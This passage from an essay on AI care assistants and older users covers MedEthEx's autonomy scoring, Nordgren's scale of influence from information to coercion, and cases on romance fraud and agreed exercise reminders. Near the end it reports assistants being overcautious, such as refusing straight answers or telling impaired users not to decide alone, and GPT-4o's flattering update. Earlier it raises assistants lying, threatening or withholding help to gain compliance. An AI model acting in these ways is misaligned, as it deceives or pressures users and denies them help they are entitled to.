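Checking more closely whether a user can make a decision also risks misjudging capable people, who sometimes give poor answers. If a capable person fails a single check 5% of the time, they will fail at least one of three independent checks about 14% of the time. To reduce this unfairness, the assistant should ask for the same evidence of understanding whether the user says yes or no, and stop testing once the user has shown that they understand. It should never conclude from a poor answer that the user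 can't decide.

With those limits, soft paternalism combined with more careful checking is the best of the four approaches. A designer still has to decide how much harm justifies asking a second question, and how much justifies calling someone else.

### A robot that scores the conflict

Software needs a more definite instruction than "use good judgement". Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* makes this point about robots for people with mild cognitive impairment. These robots will need ethical guidance to handle medication reminders and safety checks.

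In the best-known attempt to set a rule for conflicts between a person's wishes and their wellbeing, a computer learned the rule from examples. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises a doctor when a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores each option on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy.

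| Score | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve the patient's life significantly | Follows a wish that seems fully autonomous |
| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Follows a wish that seems less than fully autonomous |
| 0 | No effect on harm | No effect | Not used |
| −1 | Allows some preventable harm | Gives up some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
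| −2 | Allows severe preventable harm | Gives up a significant improvement | Not used |

A patient's decision counts as fully autonomous if they understand enough about the illness and the treatment and are sufficiently free of constraints. These constraints can be external, such as pressure or lack of money, or internal, such as pain, medication effects or irrational fears.

These scores allow 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues gave the program the right answer to four of them, based on the judgements of Buchanan and Brock and of the ethicist on their own team. In two, the doctor should accept the refusal. One patient turns down a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, and another turns down a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety. In the other two, the doctor should try again. One patient refuses chemotherapy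 because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer, and the other refuses simple, safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because he is depressed.

The program then looked for conditions that fitted all four right answers and none of the wrong ones. To compare two actions, it subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. The first action is preferable if the differences satisfy every condition in at least one of these rows:

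| Row | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 or more | −4 or more | 3 or more |
| B | −1 or more | −3 or more | −1 or more |
| C | 1 or more | −4 or more | −2 or more |
| D | −4 or more | 3 or more | −2 or more |

No difference can be lower than −4, so a condition of "−4 or more" is always true. Under the rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or give up a large benefit. The rule also gives the answers that Anderson and colleagues consider correct in the other 14 cases. Under it, the doctor should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases, including all nine in which it is fully autonomous.

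### A vitamin and a heart drug

Suppose the woman refuses a vitamin because she has heard a false rumour about it. Missing it will not harm her, but she will lose a small benefit. On another day, she refuses her blood thinner because she wrongly believes that her heart has healed. On a third day, she knows what a stroke could do to her but refuses the blood thinner because she is tired of the bruises and nosebleeds. The table gives plausible scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

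| Refusal | Accept it | Try again | Difference, preferred action first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin, false rumour | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, +2 | Accept (row B) |
| Heart drug, mistaken belief | −2, −1, +1 | +2, +1, −1 | +4, +2, −2 | Try again (row C) |
| Heart drug, understands the risk | −2, −1, +2 | +2, +1, −1 | −4, −2, +3 | Accept (row A) |

The two refusals of the heart drug differ by only one point in the autonomy score for accepting, but that point reverses the answer. The rule is essentially a numerical version of soft paternalism, except that it also lets a mistaken refusal stand if little depends on it.

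The right answer can also change during a conversation. If the assistant explains that she feels well because of the drug, and she understands the risk but still refuses, the autonomy score for accepting her refusal rises from 1 to 2. Under the rule, the assistant should then stop.

*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes Nao, a small humanoid robot programmed with a version of this rule. Nao can walk up to a patient, bring medicine and email an overseer, normally a doctor. The doctor enters when the patient should take the drug, the maximum harm and maximum loss of benefit that missing it could cause, and how long each would take to occur. As time passes, the robot recalculates the score for each possible action. It reminds the patient once reminding scores better than keeping quiet, and notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

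For example, a doctor might enter that missing the 8 a.m. blood thinner could do severe harm within 24 hours. If the harm score rises evenly, it reaches 1 at 8 p.m., and by then row C would favour notifying the doctor, provided the refusal counts as less than fully autonomous. The robot would never report a refused vitamin. Missing one does no harm, so row C doesn't apply, and the benefit difference can't exceed 2, while row D requires 3.

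But the doctor enters nothing about why the patient is refusing. Under the 2006 rule, the robot could never notify anyone about a fully autonomous refusal, because the autonomy difference would be −3 and every row that could justify notifying requires at least −2. *Robot Be Good* drops the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. In its version, the robot should challenge a decision whenever the robot would otherwise fail to prevent harm or seriously neglect the patient's welfare, and the article assumes that the patient is a competent adult. Taken literally, this version would have the robot email the doctor about the woman who understands the risk, which is hard paternalism unless she agreed to such reports beforehand.

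### What the scores leave out

The robot's decisions are easy to inspect because anyone can see which row produced an answer and dispute the scores. People can't do this with a language model that simply replies. But the scores leave out several things that matter to the woman with the blood thinner.

All 18 cases assume that the treatment helps. Trying again never scores below zero for harm, so the rule doesn't account for a patient who is right to object to the drug. If a pill makes her so dizzy that she might fall, the assistant should ask her doctor about the dose instead of pressing her to take it.

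Trying again also takes one point off autonomy, however the assistant does it, and the tenth reminder has the same deduction as the first. In the elder-care version, which Anderson and Anderson describe in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, notifying a supervisor replaces trying again, so messaging someone else has the same deduction as speaking to the user again. Most people would mind the message much more, and might start lying to the robot afterwards.

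A refusal scores either 1 or 2 for autonomy, with no separate score for when it is unclear which applies. A doctor at the bedside can ask a few questions to judge this, but a robot that hears "no" from across the room usually can't tell. The default score its makers choose will therefore determine the outcome in most of the serious cases.

The doctor also supplies the estimates of harm and benefit, so they cover only health and leave out other parts of wellbeing, such as being able to prune roses without worry.

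Anderson and Anderson themselves add that machines should act only where ethicists agree on the right answer. Ethicists broadly agree that a doctor should accept an informed refusal of treatment. They agree much less about whether an assistant may keep pressing a lonely man to go out, so on Anderson and Anderson's view a machine shouldn't decide that alone.

### From information to coercion

Trying again after a refusal can mean anything from explaining more kindly to making a threat. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, distinguishes eight methods of influence. Nordgren's advice is for care staff when a person with dementia refuses help or a device, so applying it to an assistant that does the persuading itself goes beyond the paper's original scope.

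| Method | Example from Nordgren | For an assistant that can only talk |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised information | Explaining a device at the person's own level | Open |
| Rephrasing the question | Asking her to try a new alarm because "this is just a test" | Open if the new wording is true |
| Rational persuasion | Pointing out that fall sensors bring help quickly | Open |
| Nudging | Suggesting a look at the roses instead of just going out | Open, through wording and suggested defaults |
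| Incentive | Promising ice cream after a shower | Open only if somebody will provide the reward |
| Appeal to authority | "This is doctor's orders" | Open only if a doctor did say so |
| Deception | Laying a new floor without mentioning its fall sensors | It can lie, but can't hide pills or sensors |
| Coercion | Taking someone with a fracture to hospital against her will | It can't use force, but could threaten or withhold help |

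By default, Nordgren would accept the refusal. If staff and close relatives agree that they can't accept it, because the person needs food, medicine or a wash, they may try to influence her. The first three methods fully respect her autonomy, and Nordgren thinks nudging respects it too. Stronger incentives and appeals to authority may be acceptable in more advanced dementia. Deception and coercion are probably never justified while dementia is mild, and coercion is at most a last resort for urgent, essential care in the most advanced stages.

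Nordgren is stricter about technology because a device is usually useful but not necessary, and the person may be paying for it. Hiding a GPS tracker in someone's shoes is ethically doubtful even if he often gets lost, because somebody could walk with him instead. Robots are neither essential nor beneficial enough to justify tricking or forcing anyone into using them.

The ranking is sensible, but even the mildest methods can involve deception. Nordgren counts rephrasing among the methods that put no pressure on anyone. Yet "this is just a test" is a lie if the family means to keep the alarm, and "you have always liked this, haven't you?" is hard for a person with a poor memory to dispute. An assistant that makes up a claim that someone has always liked showers is deceiving them.

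A talking assistant can do harm even though it can't use force. It could refuse to play a user's music until she has taken her pill, or say that it will be sad if she doesn't. It can also ask again every ten minutes, all day, in the same pleasant voice. Nordgren doesn't claim that the list is complete, and this kind of repetition belongs near its controlling end.

For a user with no cognitive impairment, an assistant should offer only honest information, reasons and open suggestions, unless she has asked for something stronger. For a user with dementia, it may also simplify, suggest a pleasant way of doing what is needed, or wait for a better moment. It may quote her doctor if the doctor gave that advice. It should leave any use of force to people, who can be held responsible for it, and lie only in emergencies.

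### Savings for a new friend

A 76-year-old man has been writing for six weeks to a woman he met online but has never met in person. He asks his assistant to help him send her £30,000, most of his savings, for an operation.

Almost anyone would suspect fraud, but the man's age and his wish to send the money don't show that he lacks capacity. Fraudsters deceive competent people of every age. His wish depends on his belief that the money will pay for an operation, and if there is no operation, he presumably wants to keep it. Like the man on Mill's bridge, he may not know what he is about to do, so asking him to wait is a fairly mild form of soft paternalism.

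The assistant may be able to check whether the hospital exists and how it takes payment, whether the woman's photographs appear elsewhere under another name, and whether the bank account is in her name. These checks can expose a fraud but can't prove that she is honest, because a careful fraudster will pass most of them, and software can now fake a live video call. The assistant should tell him this, because otherwise a clean result will make him overconfident.

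A short delay is easy to justify. Suppose nine in ten such friends were honest, which seems generous, and a day's wait would expose the tenth. The delay would save an average of £3,000 per request and make the honest friends wait a day. It would be much harder to justify for £50, or if the money were easy to recover. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making transfers within the country, up to £85,000. The scheme doesn't cover transfers abroad or cryptocurrency payments, and fraudsters often ask for one or the other.

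| His situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| He can decide, and wants to send an unverified friend £50 | Mention the risk once, then help |
| He can decide, and wants to send an unverified friend £30,000 that he couldn't recover | Explain why it looks like fraud, offer to check, suggest talking to his bank, and hold the payment for a day |
| He can decide, and the photographs turn out to belong to someone else, but he still wants to pay | Show him the evidence and decline to make the payment, without stopping him from going to the bank |
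| He can decide, has known the friend for years and knows what he will have left | Help, even if his children think it foolish |
| He can't grasp what he would have left to live on, however the assistant explains it | Don't pay; involve the person he chose earlier or whoever has authority over his money |

The case of the stolen photographs is the hardest. The man may say that the woman was shy and used photographs of someone prettier. Concluding that anyone who believes this has lost capacity would relabel disagreement as incapacity, as critics of the sliding scale fear. The assistant can decline without calling him incapable. Money sent to a thief helps the thief rob other people, which is a reason to refuse even if the man would accept the loss himself.

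How the assistant raises its doubts may matter as much as what it finds. Fraudsters often warn their victims that banks and relatives will try to interfere, so a blunt warning can seem to confirm the story. It may work better to ask the user what he would expect to find if the woman were genuine, and then look for it with him. The assistant could also pretend that it had tried to make the transfer and failed. That might save his money tonight, but he would still believe in her and could pay another way tomorrow, with no reason to consult the assistant again.

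### The exercise she asked to be pressed about

In January a 79-year-old woman with a new hip asked her assistant to make her do her exercises every morning. "Don't let me off if I make excuses," she told it. When it reminded her one morning in March, she said, "Not today."

Anderson and colleagues' rule would have the assistant give up at once, even if laziness had clouded her judgement. Missing one session does no real harm and loses her a small benefit, so the case scores the same as the refused vitamin. That seems wrong, because she asked the assistant not to give up so easily. The rule misses this because none of its three duties covers keeping an agreement. W. D. Ross, the philosopher whose list of duties inspired the program, included keeping promises, but the shorter list from medical ethics that Anderson and colleagues used leaves it out. The rule also subtracts a point of autonomy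 for pressing her, although she had asked to be pressed.

Philosophers call an arrangement like hers a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Ulysses expected to lose his judgement when he heard the song, but a woman who is tired on a wet morning can still judge for herself, so she can cancel the arrangement whenever she likes. Her case is therefore easier than that of someone who stated her wishes before developing dementia and can no longer reconsider them.

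The assistant can't tell from her two words whether she is cancelling or making the kind of excuse she warned it about, so it should ask why. It can't see whether she is in pain, and if her hip has started to hurt in a new way, the exercises may have to wait until she has spoken to her physiotherapist. If she just doesn't feel like it, the assistant may press her once, preferably by reminding her of her own reason for exercising, such as the walking holiday she wanted to be fit for. If she still refuses, it should leave her alone for the day. If she refuses all week, it can ask whether she wants to change the arrangement.

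She can easily make up a single missed morning, but missing months of them may leave her permanently stiffer, so the assistant has better reason to raise the pattern than to argue about one day. She should also be able to switch the reminders off, which An calls control autonomy, even though she once asked for no mercy. If she says "Stop asking me about this," the assistant should stop pressing her immediately.

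Suppose instead that she now has dementia and doesn't remember asking. The assistant can tell her that she did and that she had a holiday in mind. If that means something to her, she may get up. If she is puzzled or annoyed, it should stop, since she can no longer recognise the pressure as her own idea and will feel that a stranger is ordering her about. It can try again later with something she enjoys, perhaps a song she used to dance to.

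This would be simpler if the assistant had also asked her in January how many times she wanted it to press her, which excuses she would consider good, and when the arrangement should lapse unless she renewed it.

### Too compliant or too protective

Assistants already make mistakes in both directions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Such agreeableness is especially dangerous for a man who wants to hear that his online friend is genuine. Kolb's test of advice on fake bus stops suggested a similar weakness in dementia care.

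The interviews by Meng and colleagues include another example of excessive caution besides the reminder that needed a relative's face scan. A 65-year-old woman called her diet app an "uncertain master" because it would offer only general advice. A doctor in the same study, however, liked hearing a system admit that it wasn't sure, because a confident error can do real damage. An assistant should admit uncertainty about a diagnosis, but it can give a clear answer to a simpler question, such as whether a soup is salty.

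Some systems went further and questioned whether the user should decide. One told a 70-year-old man with mild impairment that he shouldn't decide by himself and should show its advice to his daughter. She read it and told him what to do. The system could have asked whether he wanted a second opinion, which would have protected him just as well and left the choice with him. Its response was probably condescending if it would have given a 40-year-old a straight answer to the same question.

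These accounts come from users of many different products, so they don't show how often such refusals happen. In one account, a warning told a 68-year-old woman with mild impairment that she shouldn't handle a matter herself and should contact her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. A company looking at its records could easily mistake her obedience for a successful intervention. A better warning would have told her what could go wrong and asked her what she wanted to do.
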